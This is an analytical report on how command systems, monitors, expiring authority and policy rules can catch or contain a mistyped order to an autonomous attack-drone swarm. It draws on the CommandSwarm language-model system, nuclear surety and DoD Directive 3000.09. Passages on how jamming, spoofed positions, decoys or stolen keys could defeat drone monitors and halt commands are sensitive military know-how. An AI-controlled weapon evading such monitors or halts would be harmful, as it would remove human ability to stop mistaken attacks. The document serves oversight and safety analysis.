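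The drone chose the vehicle, but people had set the parameters of the mission. According to the headline of *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, September 2026), the drone relied on a human-drawn map. If those people had mapped the wrong valley, the drone would have searched there instead.

Better sensors would not have corrected the mistake. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), the company's account of what appears to be a separate test, says that the drone estimated the target's position to within one or two metres. That is accurate enough to hit a vehicle, but it does not show whether the vehicle is in the right valley.

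According to Scaleout, the software also scores everything the drone has detected and selects the target with the highest score. In a valley containing only farm vehicles, it would still select one if it mistook them for military vehicles. The software can also send the drone to the last known position of a target that has disappeared from view. This could take the drone off the map unless an area limit overrides the pursuit, and Scaleout's account does not mention one.

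The test was a single success with a pilot standing by. It showed that a drone can find and attack a target within limits that people set, but it did not measure how often people would set the wrong limits.

### When the radio link fails

A drone like the Swedish one can finish an attack without a radio link, so its designers have to decide in advance whether it should do so when it loses contact with the people in charge.

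| After losing the link | If the order was wrong | If the order was right | What else can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | The attack stops | The attack fails, but the army may keep the drone | The battery may be too low, or the enemy may follow the drone to its crew |
| Land | The attack stops sooner | The attack fails, and the enemy may capture the drone | It may land among civilians while still armed |
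| Wait | The attack pauses, and a halt order may arrive | The attack starts late | A circling drone uses up its battery and is easier to shoot down |
| Continue | The attack goes on | The attack goes on | Nobody can correct a later mistake either |

Returning or landing when contact is lost is safer for civilians, because a wrong order can then do harm only while someone can still withdraw it. But an enemy that knew the rule could use jammers to send the whole force home. Jamming is already routine in Ukraine, and Fortune reports that many American drones have been unable to perform there. Shield AI, an American company, spent eight months changing its V-BAT surveillance drone before it passed Ukrainian jamming tests.

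An army might reject a rule that drones must stop when jammed, because the rule would end far more correct attacks than mistaken ones. As a rough calculation, if the army flies 1,000 missions, jamming interrupts half of them, and one order in 1,000 is wrong, the rule will end 500 missions, of which an average of 0.5 will have a wrong order. The army would therefore give up about 1,000 correct attacks for every mistaken one it stopped. If each abandoned attack led to the death of one of its soldiers, about 1,000 soldiers would die for each mistaken attack stopped. An attack by 1,000 drones would kill the same number of people if each strike killed one person.

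Those numbers are invented, and some of them probably favour the army. Many attacks could be abandoned without soldiers dying as a result, because the army could try again an hour later. Soldiers have also accepted dangers that the families in Area 14 have not, and a mistaken attack could start a war. But the enemy would probably jam far more than half the missions once it learned that jamming stopped them.

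Companies that sell battlefield software tend to favour machines that keep working when they lose their connection. TechRadar headlined its interview with Hellander with the argument that resilience comes from designing for disconnection. In a June test, Scaleout disconnected one of its ground computers from the network, and the computer kept analysing images and sent its results once the link returned, according to Tom's Hardware. That is harmless when the computer only analyses images, but an armed drone that kept working in the same way would report its attacks only after it had made them.

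Russia may already have accepted this danger. In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, the American think tank CSIS judges that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous system in combat and has kept developing its use despite the resulting civilian casualties. Its evidence includes Ukrainian examinations of the V2U, the drone whose coloured wings set the order of attack. This suggests that an army under pressure will tolerate such losses, though it does not show that a radio link would have saved those civilians.

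An army could set different rules for what its drones do when they lose contact, depending on where they are. They might continue over open sea, where warships look unlike other vessels, but return if they are near a town. They could also wait a few minutes first, in case the interruption is short. This seems better than one rule for every mission, but it requires a good map and a reliable position, and the enemy may be interfering with satellite navigation at the same time.

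A design for civilian drones shows why the purpose of the mission matters. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026) describes a swarm that searches for a missing person. If the swarm loses its link to the ground, the drones make a new plan among themselves and carry on. A drone that loses contact with the others returns to base at a height reserved for it, so that returning drones don't collide. A drone lands if its satellite position becomes too imprecise.

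Carrying on after losing contact makes sense for a rescue swarm, because the drones are unarmed and the missing person could die if they stopped searching. An armed swarm with the same rule would keep attacking after everyone who could halt it had lost contact.

### A simple monitor over complex software

Engineers can enforce limits with a method called run-time assurance. They place a small, simple program, the monitor, between the drone's complex software and its controls. The complex software plans the flight, recognises objects and coordinates with other drones, while the monitor only checks whether the drone stays within a few fixed limits. If the drone comes too close to one, the monitor overrides the complex software and carries out a simple manoeuvre, such as turning back.

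For example, a drone might be chasing a truck towards the edge of Area 41. The complex software may give the chase a high score and keep going. When the drone is 200 metres from the boundary, the monitor turns it round, whatever the score. The engineers need to verify only the monitor and the turn, which is a much smaller job than understanding every decision the complex software could make or finding the errors in millions of lines of code.

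Giacomossi and colleagues put the monitor on separate hardware, so it should keep working if the swarm software crashes. In their worked example, a motor loses 40 per cent of its thrust. The monitor detects the fault within 50 milliseconds and restricts the drone's speed within another 50, and the neighbouring drones take over its search area within half a second. These are design figures, because nobody has yet built or flown the system.

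They also calculate how good the monitor would have to be. Their target is fewer than one uncontrolled crash in 10 million flight hours. They assume that the flight computer makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, and that the monitor's own hardware fails dangerously once in 100 million. If *C* is the share of errors that the monitor catches, the target requires

10<sup>−4</sup> × (1 − *C*) + 10<sup>−8</sup> < 10<sup>−7</sup>

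This gives *C* > 0.9991, so the monitor may miss at most 9 errors in 10,000. If the flight computer were ten times less reliable, the limit would be 9 in 100,000.

The calculation assumes that the monitor and the software it checks fail independently, but Giacomossi and colleagues acknowledge that a fault in a shared power supply or clock could disable both. The extra hardware is also heavy, so they intend the design for drones of more than 10 kilograms. Armies buy small, cheap drones in the largest numbers, and many of those would have either no such protection or a weaker software version.

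A monitor in an armed drone would work better for some limits than for others. A small program can compare the drone's position, the time and the number of attacks with fixed values. Telling a tank from a bus is much harder, and the monitor would need its own image software to do it. It would then no longer be simple, and it might make the same mistakes as the software it was checking.

A monitor also enforces whatever boundary people store in it. If they draw the permitted area around Area 14, a perfect monitor will keep the drones inside Area 14.

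### What testing can prove

The rescue swarm's designers set a maximum rate for each hazard, based partly on civil aircraft standards. Nobody has measured whether the swarm would meet these targets. The last column of the table shows how long the swarm would have to fly without a failure to support each target at 95 per cent confidence.

| Hazard | Target: less than one in | Failure-free hours needed |
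|---|---|---|
| Several drones collide with one another or the ground | 1 billion hours | 3 billion |
| Someone unauthorised controls the swarm | 1 billion hours | 3 billion |
| One drone crashes out of control | 10 million hours | 30 million |
| The command link fails | 100,000 hours | 300,000 |
| The swarm does not detect the missing person | 1,000 hours | 3,000 |

The last column comes from the "rule of three". If failures occur at a constant rate *λ* per hour, the chance of flying *T* hours without one is e<sup>−*λT*</sup>. That chance falls to about 5 per cent when *λT* is 3, so *T* has to be 3 divided by *λ*. A system that failed more often than the target rate would be unlikely to pass the test. The same rule gave the 3,000 trials for the chain of language models.

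Testing a target of one in a billion would take 3 billion flight hours, or about 342,000 years for one drone. A fleet of 10,000 drones flying day and night would need 34 years, and a single failure would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours. The target for the command link is much easier to test, because a thousand drones could complete the required 300,000 hours in less than two weeks.

Fleet testing is less informative than its total flight hours suggest. If 10,000 identical drones fly for an hour in the same weather with the same orders, they complete 10,000 flight hours. But a shared fault that only an unusual order can trigger has had at most one chance to appear.

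Hours without an incident are especially weak evidence that a swarm is safe from unauthorised control. Equipment wears out at a fairly steady rate, but an intruder may look for a weakness for years and then use it every day. To meet this target, Giacomossi and colleagues rely on encryption that lets each drone verify who sent a message, and their reliability calculation covers only crashes. The table of hazards omits a valid order that sends drones to the wrong place, which encryption would let through. Such an order would waste time on a rescue mission, but it could be the worst hazard in an armed swarm.

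The command-link target would not be met in a war either, because an enemy jammer can break the link many times in an afternoon. The target may be reasonable for peacetime rescuers with two radios on every drone.

Formal proof can cover cases that no test would reach. Engineers describe a program mathematically and prove that it always follows a certain rule. They could prove, for instance, that the rescue drone's monitor orders a landing whenever the satellite position becomes too imprecise. The proof would apply to every possible input as long as its assumptions held, including that the power supply and sensors work.

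But a proof cannot show that the engineers chose the right rule. The monitor measures how precise the position appears to be, and an enemy's false signal can appear very precise, so the drone could fly to the wrong place without breaking the rule. Giacomossi and colleagues have not yet verified their monitor with a proof, and they say that checking the software that makes the swarm's new plans is an open research problem.

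Simulation can supply the test hours that real flights cannot. A simulator that ran 1,000 times faster than real time on each of 1,000 computers would complete three billion hours in about four months. It could include thousands of wrong orders, jammed radios and crowded roads without hurting anyone. But a simulator contains only the events its makers thought of, so an error that surprises everyone in a war was probably missing from it. Stumborg and colleagues say that tests should represent the depth, breadth and complexity of the real environment as far as practicable.

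### The landmine precedent

Governments have already set failure rates for anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery or aircraft, which keep working after soldiers have left them. In 1996 they adopted Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which experts now discuss autonomous weapons. The protocol requires two safeguards in these mines.

Each mine must destroy itself, and no more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to do so within 30 days. Each must also have a backup called self-deactivation, which permanently disables the mine when a part it needs, such as its battery, runs out. With both features, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. Of 100,000 activated mines, up to 10,000 could fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, but no more than 100 could still work after 120 days.

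Neither safeguard has to be extraordinarily reliable. If they fail independently, a self-destruction failure rate of one in ten and a backup failure rate of one in a hundred are enough to reach one in 1,000. An army can also test these figures. By the same statistical reasoning, it would have to test 29 mines without a failure to support the 10 per cent limit, and about 3,000 to support the limit of one in 1,000. Those tests are expensive, but far easier than flying for three billion hours.

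A limit set by battery life works without a map, satellite signal or radio message, and it doesn't depend on software to tell a bus from a tank. A rule for drones could require the explosive charge to become permanently harmless soon after the mission ends, with a backup that works in a different way. If one drone in 1,000 failed to disarm, about ten would remain armed out of 10,000 that had landed without exploding.

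The time limits for landmines, however, would be far too long for a drone attack. Most countries also decided that these safeguards were not enough for mines, and joined the 1997 Ottawa treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines even if they destroy themselves. Supporters of self-destructing mines argued that they remove most of the danger to people who return after a war. Opponents answered that some fail to destroy themselves, and that a working mine cannot tell a soldier from a child during its 30 days. Drones with a one-hour limit would face a similar objection, because 1,000 of them could make all their attacks on Area 14 within the hour.

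## Command systems that catch or contain a wrong order

If a commander types 14 when she means 41, nothing stored in a drone can reveal the mistake. The command system has a better chance of catching it, because the order passes through that system before any drone receives it, and reports of the first attacks come back the same way. An army can use the minutes before release to check the order and, if the mistake gets through, can still limit the harm in the minutes that follow.

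The order for Area 14 is again the example, with 1,000 one-way attack drones that attack at a steady rate over an hour. The commander expects about 60 enemy vehicles in Area 41, while about 2,000 cars and buses are on the roads of Area 14. All figures for this order are illustrative.

### Checks before release

Soldiers already read orders back to make sure they heard them correctly, but a commander who hears her own words repeated may miss a wrong number just as she missed it when typing. A read-back in plain terms would describe the place as "the roads around the town where the people of Area 41 are now living", and she would very probably stop the order when she heard that. The description has to come from a map or the evacuation records, because software that builds it from the order can only repeat the mistake.

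A simulation can also show her what the order would do. The software applies the order to the latest picture of the ground, counts the vehicles covered, and reports 2,000. It should ask for her own estimate first, because if she sees 2,000 before committing to 60, she may think of a reason why 2,000 is right. An implausible number exposed false data in September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a surprise attack with only five missiles made no sense, so he reported a malfunction. Scharre writes that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as launches. The simulation can still miss an error if its picture is out of date. A picture from before the evacuation might show 90 vehicles in Area 14, which is close enough to 60 that she might not notice anything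 wrong.

The software can compare the target area with a list of hospitals, schools and refuges, and hold the order if the area overlaps any of them. An American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells over military bases works somewhat like this. It automatically draws a no-fire zone around every friendly aircraft, and an operator verifies each target before the system fires. Radar can track friendly aircraft continuously, but nobody tracks refugees that way, so someone has to keep the list of refuges up to date.

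Authenticating the sender cannot catch a commander's typing mistake, but it can catch changes made in transit if she signs the final instructions to the drones instead of her original sentence. A digital signature stops matching if anything in the message changes, so the drones would reject an order that had lost the word "enemy" on its way to them. The software would have to translate and divide up the order before she signed, and she would need a version she could read.

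The last check is a second person with independent information. The commander enters the area from her battle plan, a second officer enters it from a separate written copy of the decision, and the computer compares the two. If each of them mistypes one order in 1,000 and their mistakes are independent, both will mistype one order in a million, and even then their entries will usually differ. If the second officer just reads the commander's entry off her screen and approves it, the error rate stays at one in 1,000.

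During the Kosovo war in 1999, an American F-15E crew avoided hitting what was apparently a church because their weapon's camera gave them information independent of their orders. Scharre quotes an account in which the crew launched the weapon at coordinates that headquarters had given them for a Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and they saw the outline of a steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field.

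| Check | What happens to the order for Area 14 | Chance that the check misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain read-back | The commander hears a description of a refuge | 30 per cent |
| Simulation | The forecast is 2,000 vehicles, and she expected 60 | 20 per cent |
| Protected sites | The area overlaps a listed refuge | 10 per cent |
| Authentication | The order passes, because the sender is genuine | 100 per cent |
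| Second officer | He enters 41, and the numbers do not match | 10 per cent |

If the five checks fail independently, the chance that all of them miss a wrong order is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.0006, or 6 in 10,000. But the read-back, the simulation and the list may all rely on the same map of where civilians are. If that map is out of date for 5 per cent of orders, and all three checks then fail together, about 56 wrong orders in 10,000 get through. If the second officer also uses that map, all five checks together miss about 506 in 10,000, or one wrong order in twenty.

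### A language model behind fixed checks

*CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) describes a working system that puts several checks between a spoken order and a swarm. The system translates speech or text from various languages into English, and a model trained as a safety classifier rejects any command that is unsafe or outside the swarm's intended work. A language model then writes a behaviour tree, a plan that sets out what each robot does, under what conditions, and what it tries next if a step fails. The language model's instructions list all the actions and conditions it may use.

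Finally a parser, an ordinary program with fixed rules, reads the plan. If the plan is badly formed or contains anything not on the approved list, the system stops and returns an error. The language model therefore cannot start anything by itself. This design is sensible because engineers can inspect every rule in the parser, which they cannot do with a model of ten billion parameters.

Majeed and Majid compared eleven freely available models on five short tasks, such as finding a target and freezing beside it. They tested the best three on 50 further commands, and then gave one of them, Falcon3, extra training on 2,063 artificial pairs of commands and plans. The share of its plans that the parser accepted depended heavily on whether the instructions included worked examples:

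| Worked examples given | Before extra training | After extra training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 per cent | 72 per cent |
| One | 86 per cent | 92 per cent |
| Two | 94 per cent | 98 per cent |

With only 50 commands, the difference between 94 and 98 per cent is two plans. The figures also measure only whether a plan passes the parser, and Majeed and Majid acknowledge that a plan can pass and still do something the operator didn't want. They tested the swarm only in simulation. They did not test the safety classifier separately, so nobody knows how many dangerous commands it would let through.

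They intend the system for research, teaching and controlled settings. For real-world use, they call for further safeguards, including human approval of sensitive tasks, limits on where the robots may go, an emergency stop and monitoring while the robots run.

An order with "14" in it would pass every stage. A classifier for an army has to accept orders to attack, and a plan to search an area and strike vehicles would be well formed and contain only approved actions. The parser would catch the mistake only if its rules also compared the area with the list of refuges. That check would be easy to add and much more dependable than relying on a language model to detect the mistake. CommandSwarm can also log each accepted command with its translation, plan and result, so investigators could at least find out where a wrong number entered.

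### Containing the order after release

If the order for Area 14 gets past every check and nobody halts it, the drones make 1,000 attacks. A supervisor who halts them after ten minutes, as in the earlier example, limits the attacks to 167. Other measures can reduce the number further, and some work even if nobody notices the mistake.

An army can send a small part of the force first. If 20 drones go ahead and the other 980 stay on the ground until someone has checked the results, a mistake can cause at most 20 attacks. CrowdStrike adopted the same approach for its updates after its 2024 failure. At the assumed rate, 20 drones make one attack every three minutes, so the staff would have five to examine after 15 minutes. One picture of a burning bus should be enough for them to stop the rest. A subtler error could go unnoticed. If only one target in ten is civilian, there is a 59 per cent chance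 that all five attacks look right. The first drones could also just film the vehicles they would have attacked, which would harm no one, but both methods warn the enemy.

Expiring authority is permission to attack that lapses after a set time unless a person renews it. With three-minute permission and no renewal, the drones would make 50 attacks. Unlike a halt order, expiring authority can still stop the drones when the radio fails. If the supervisor sends a halt after ten minutes and a ridge again blocks the signal to 100 of the drones, those drones carry on, and the total rises from 167 attacks to 250. If the drones had ten-minute permission instead, the ones behind the ridge would stop with the others because no renewal would have reached them.

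Jamming would stop correct attacks too, as it would with drones that return when they lose contact. An army could reduce this problem with a setting that Scharre calls "fail-dangerous". Under it, a vehicle that loses contact may still attack targets that people approved in advance and use limited force to defend itself, but it may not pick new targets. Renewal can also become a habit. An hour of three-minute permissions takes 19 renewals, and by the tenth an officer may be pressing the button without looking. Asking her to identify the last few things the drones hit would make the renewal slower but a better check.

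An automatic halt can compare the pace of attacks with what the commander expected. She expected attacks on 60 vehicles in an hour, or one a minute, so she might set the force to stop if it makes more than 10 attacks in any two minutes. Over Area 14 the drones make nearly 17 attacks a minute, so the eleventh attack triggers the halt after 40 seconds. If the halt takes another 20 seconds to reach the drones, they will have made about 17 attacks.

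Stock exchanges use a similar device. On 6 May 2010 automated trading helped drive one of the main American share indexes down by nearly 10 per cent within minutes. Regulators responded with "circuit breakers" that suspend trading when prices fall too fast. Scharre reports that a handful of these trip on an average day, and that more than 1,000 did on one day in August 2015. A false alarm does little harm on an exchange, because trading can resume soon afterwards. In a battle, if 60 tanks came round a bend together, the drones would stop after destroying a dozen or so. Scharre notes that nobody in a war can call "time out" for both sides, so the tanks would keep moving. The mistake at Minab would not have triggered the halt either, because two missiles are not an unusual rate of attack.

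Finally, an army can divide the force into separate groups, such as five groups of 200 drones, each with its own software, cryptographic keys and officer to enter orders. If one officer types 14 by mistake, only 200 drones go to the wrong place, and a halt after ten minutes limits the attacks to 33. Dividing the force does not help if a clerk copies one wrong order to all five officers and they enter it as received.

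| Measure | Attacks on Area 14 | Deaths, at 0.3 per attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 300 |
| A supervisor halts the drones after ten minutes | 167 | 50 |
| Twenty drones go first, and someone checks the results | 20 at most | 6 |
| Permission lapses after three minutes | 50 | 15 |
| Automatic halt above 10 attacks in two minutes | 17 | 5 |
| Five groups, one wrong order, a halt after ten minutes | 33 | 10 |

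The measures can interfere with one another. A first wave of 20 drones makes less than one attack every two minutes, so a halt set at 10 would never trip during the trial. Someone would have to lower the threshold for the first wave and remember to raise it again.

Armies have also been reluctant to accept the drawbacks of separate software. The US Army spent about a year testing two versions of its new command network, one from Anduril with the 4th Infantry Division and one from Lockheed Martin with the 25th. In June 2026 it chose Anduril to lead the common data layer for both, in a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion, and Lockheed now helps to install Anduril's product, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Armies usually have good reasons for such a choice, since units with the same software can share data more easily and there is only one system to maintain. But a fault in the shared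 layer could affect both divisions.

### What nuclear weapons can teach

Armed forces have more experience preventing unwanted attacks with nuclear weapons than with any other weapon. The *Nuclear Surety* chapter of the Department of Defense's nuclear handbook sets out what insiders call the "always/never rule", which is that a weapon must always work when the President orders its use and must never detonate otherwise.

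The two halves of the rule conflict, because every lock that prevents an unwanted explosion could also jam when someone gives a real order. The military also measures the "always" half. Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) describes an American instruction for testing how likely crews are to receive a valid launch message and carry out every step. Warning systems face the same conflict. Radar reflections from the moon and a training tape fed into the live system have both caused false alarms. As The Nation's *Eric Schlosser and the Illusion of Nuclear Weapons Safety* points out, crews who know this might mistake a real attack for another malfunction. As part of the Pentagon's answer, a Department of Defense directive requires officials to consider how any decision about safety, security or control affects the other two.

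A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming or launching until someone enters the right code. The crews of long-range missiles, submarines and bombers also need a code from outside, which arrives only with an authorised order. The two-person rule requires at least two screened people to be present with a nuclear weapon, and each must know the task well enough to spot a wrong action by the other. The Titan II missile's designers enforced this rule by requiring the crew to turn two keys at the same time and placing the switches too far apart for one person to reach both, according to *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018).

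Modern American warheads also contain two independent electrical gates. One opens only when a person enters a signal that the weapon does not store. The other opens only if the weapon senses the correct flight pattern, such as a missile's climb out of the atmosphere and its return. A wrong signal locks the gate in the safe position. If a fire or crash is severe enough to threaten the gates, a weaker part that the weapon needs to detonate is supposed to fail first. The standard allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of accidental detonation over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions.

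Some of this would suit drones well. They could leave the depot locked and receive permission to attack only from outside, for one mission, with an expiry time. Their designers could make sure that a damaged part leaves the explosive charge safe. Other parts of the nuclear system depend on there being few weapons and hardly any orders to use them:

- Two people for every weapon would mean 2,000 people for 1,000 drones, so in practice the rule could apply only to the order.
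- A gate that recognises a missile's path relies on the path being predictable. A drone that searches for vehicles has no fixed path, and its route over Area 14 would look much like its route over Area 41.
- Guards and fences protect nuclear warheads, whereas attack drones crash behind enemy lines every day, with any keys they carry still inside.
- An order to use a nuclear weapon would be the most unusual event of a crew's careers. A drone headquarters might enter codes hundreds of times a day, and by the end of a week nobody would give them much thought.

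Nuclear codes and keys guard against thieves, accidents and rogue officers, but they do not check whether the President has chosen the right target, because the system exists to carry out his order. A permissive action link on every drone would therefore have opened for the commander who typed 14, because she was authorized to give the order. The nuclear measure that would help most with her mistake is the requirement that the second person understand the task.

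### Access controls in the US Army's new network

Keys and second officers are useful only if the network can distinguish one user from another. According to an internal memo from September 2025, the Army's new command network could not do this adequately. The network, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril was building the prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and others.

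Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote the memo. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), a Reuters report, quotes Chiulli's finding that "we cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing". Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no log of what they did. Some applications from other companies had not been through the Army's security assessment. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three more each had over 200 flaws that still needed assessing. Chiulli wanted the Army to treat the system as "very high risk" because an enemy could probably get in and stay undetected.

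Anduril said that the memo described an outdated version and that it had already dealt with the problems. Palantir said that nobody had found any vulnerabilities in its platform. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said the memo was part of a process for sorting and reducing security risks, and Collins (2025) reported that the Army considered the risks resolved. A careful army should review a prototype harshly before wider use. Officials told Axios that by August 2026 every application went through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before it entered the network, and that teams kept scanning it afterwards (*How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, 2026). These assurances come from the people responsible for the network, and outsiders have little other evidence.

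The memo does not report a wrong order, and NGC2 does not control swarms, but such faults would disable many of the safeguards against one. If any user can open any application, one person might be able to enter an order and also approve it as the second officer. Without a log, investigators might never learn who typed 14, or whether an intruder had changed it. A user with no need for the army's list of refuges might also edit it, so even a perfect list could become wrong.

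The programme has been under pressure both to prove that it works and to move faster. In December 2025 Congress was considering whether to withhold half the programme's funding until there was enough proof that it worked, according to The Washington Times (2025). In 2026 the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* quoted an official saying the biggest risk to national security was "not moving fast enough".

### Delay in combat

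That official has a point, because checks take time and targets move. If the read-back, simulation and second officer together take three minutes, a tank column driving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 1.5 kilometres. During a fifteen-minute trial with a first wave, the column covers another 7.5 kilometres and may have left Area 41.

Armies are also buying command networks largely to remove such pauses. An Anduril manager said NGC2 aims to "shorten the time it takes to conduct fires", according to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025). The company says that in a live exercise in Colorado, howitzer crews using its software fired within seconds, while crews using the old method had delays. A mandatory three-minute check would cancel most of that gain.

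An army can reserve its full set of checks for orders that could do great harm. An order to send three drones against one tank may need none of them, while an order to send 1,000 drones to search an area could justify them all, since a force that large usually takes a while to launch anyway. Reserving checks this way helps only if officers do not split large orders into small ones to avoid the wait.

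Defence against incoming missiles leaves no time for any of these checks. Scharre counts at least 30 countries with defensive systems that can fire automatically while a person supervises. He finds the danger more manageable with these systems, partly because the crew sits beside the weapon on a ship, base or vehicle. The controls are wired, so they don't rely on radio. If the software stops responding, someone can disable the weapon by hand, which is impossible with a drone flying over Area 14.

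### When safeguards cause new failures

A safeguard can also cause the accident it was supposed to prevent. The standby rule for Patriot batteries, introduced after the loss of the British Tornado in 2003, may be an example. On 2 April, interference produced a false missile on one battery's screen, and an operator switched the battery to "ready" to prepare for an attack. By Scharre's account, it was still set to fire automatically, so making it ready amounted to an order to shoot, and it destroyed the US Navy's F/A-18. The operator either did not know about the setting or forgot it. Other accounts say the operator approved the target, so the sequence is in some dispute. If Scharre is right, the standby rule hid the danger of the automatic setting until the operator made the battery ready.

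Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that extra protection can backfire in this way. He was writing about plans to add guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, summarises Sagan's three reasons and adds a fourth.

The extra safeguards may share a weakness. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, one tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators. In a command system, the read-back, the simulation and the second officer might all rely on the same map.

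People also check less carefully when they know that others are checking. Norman cites NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down, even though more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. Suppose one careful officer misses 10 per cent of wrong orders. If the army replaces her with three who each relax and miss half, together they will miss 12.5 per cent.

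People can take more risks when a system is safer, as drivers may go faster when they wear seat belts. If the commander typed the wrong area in one of every 1,000 orders when nobody checked her, and in one of every 100 once she relied on software that catches 90 per cent of these errors, then one in every 1,000 orders would still go out with the wrong area, the same rate as before.

Norman adds that dedicated workers bypass safeguards that slow them down. They prop open locked doors and write down passwords because they know the work must be done, while the danger may never arise. A drone officer whose soldiers are under fire has a much stronger reason to do the same, and might leave the second officer's login open on a spare screen.

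Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepts that extra guards can cause problems and suggests some further ones. But he argues that these problems only show the need to think carefully about how many guards to use. Adding guards could still bring a substantial benefit, he says, and he notes that Sagan acknowledges this. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested the three mechanisms in a computer simulation of a simple security system, and the results supported two of them, shared weaknesses and careless checking. A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how common it is among real guards or officers.

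Bunn's reply seems right for drone orders too. In the earlier calculation, the second officer, who had his own documents, cut the number of wrong orders missed from 506 to 56 in 10,000 when the map was unreliable. A sixth check based on the same map would have made hardly any difference. An army would do better to use its three minutes for two checks with separate sources than for six checks that share one source.

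### The halt command as a target

A command that can stop 10,000 drones at once would be very useful to the enemy. Each person who can send it quickly is another person the enemy can rob, bribe or impersonate.

If each of five groups of 200 drones has its own halt key, a stolen key would stop 200 drones instead of 1,000. A genuine halt takes longer, though. If the supervisor needs 30 seconds for each group, the last one gets the message two minutes after the first, and over Area 14 that would mean about 17 more attacks. With expiring authority, there is no halt command to steal, but the enemy can try to jam the renewals. An enemy who guessed the limit that triggers an automatic halt could send out a cluster of cheap decoy vehicles and wait for the drones to stop.

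Scharre calls it a strange choice to cut a drone's radio link after launch, though some armies might be tempted to do so to keep intruders from using it. Cutting the link would make an intrusion slightly less likely but far more harmful, because nobody could take back control. Malicious software could still get into the drone during maintenance, for example from a memory stick.

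## Rules, reviews and treaties

Nearly every safeguard against a command error takes time, costs money or prevents attacks an army wants to make, so officers under pressure may leave it out unless a rule requires it. Governments have written directives for their own forces, promised to review new weapons before using them, and spent more than a decade discussing a treaty. Most of these rules are meant to make weapons reliable and to keep a person responsible for them. The drones over Area 14 were reliable and the commander was responsible for them, so a rule can achieve both aims without preventing a mistake like hers.

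### The American directive

The most detailed public rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). It permits autonomous weapons if their design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the department's policy.

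An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before troops use it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. In the second review, the officials must verify that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, that trained operators can understand its controls and switch it off, and that someone will watch for changes in its data or use that could make it fail.

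The directive requires the weapon to complete its attacks within a time and an area "consistent with commander and operator intentions", or else stop or get more input from the operator. This requirement should prevent the attack on Area 14, because the commander intended Area 41. But testers would probably check it by entering an area and seeing whether the drones stayed inside, and these drones would pass. The directive lists human error and faulty interaction between people and machines among the causes of failure, so strict reviewers could demand software that questions a mistyped area, though nothing obliges them to.

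The directive sets no limit on how many drones one order may send. Reviewers must match testing to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. For a swarm of 1,000 drones, they could add up the damage potential of all the drones, as Scharre recommended in 2016, or consider each drone separately.

Some weapons need no senior review, depending on how the army intends to use them:

| Intended use | Senior review | Reason |
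|---|---|---|
| Drones attack any vehicle in an area | Required | The drones select the targets |
| Missiles strike 1,000 buildings on a list | Not required | People selected every building |
| Drones attack one particular formation of tanks | Not required | People selected the formation |
| A crewed ship's guns shoot down incoming missiles while an operator supervises | Not required | The directive exempts this kind of defence |

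The strike on the school in Minab began with a list of buildings. Exempting such lists makes sense in a rule about machines that choose targets, but an outdated database can send a thousand missiles to the wrong places even if no autonomous weapon is involved. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

### Changes since 2012

*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) explains the first major revision of the directive since 2012, when Scharre led the group that drafted the original. The 2012 text required weapons to complete their attacks within the intended time. The 2023 text added the intended area, which better addresses accidents like the one in Area 14. The revision also added the department's ethical principles for AI, which call for the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

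Other changes loosened the rules a little. The 2023 version added the defense of uncrewed vehicles to the list of exemptions. It also dropped a 2012 requirement that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle must not pick new targets by itself if it loses communications. The new text partly replaces that requirement by exempting a semi-autonomous weapon only if it has no autonomous mode.

Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revision turned a vague review process into a clear procedure, with a flow chart and a working group. They said it imposed no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected to the secrecy. As of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review, and in January 2023 an official declined to comment on individual systems. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the department had built no such weapons, had reviewed some in secret, or had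 relied on the exemptions.

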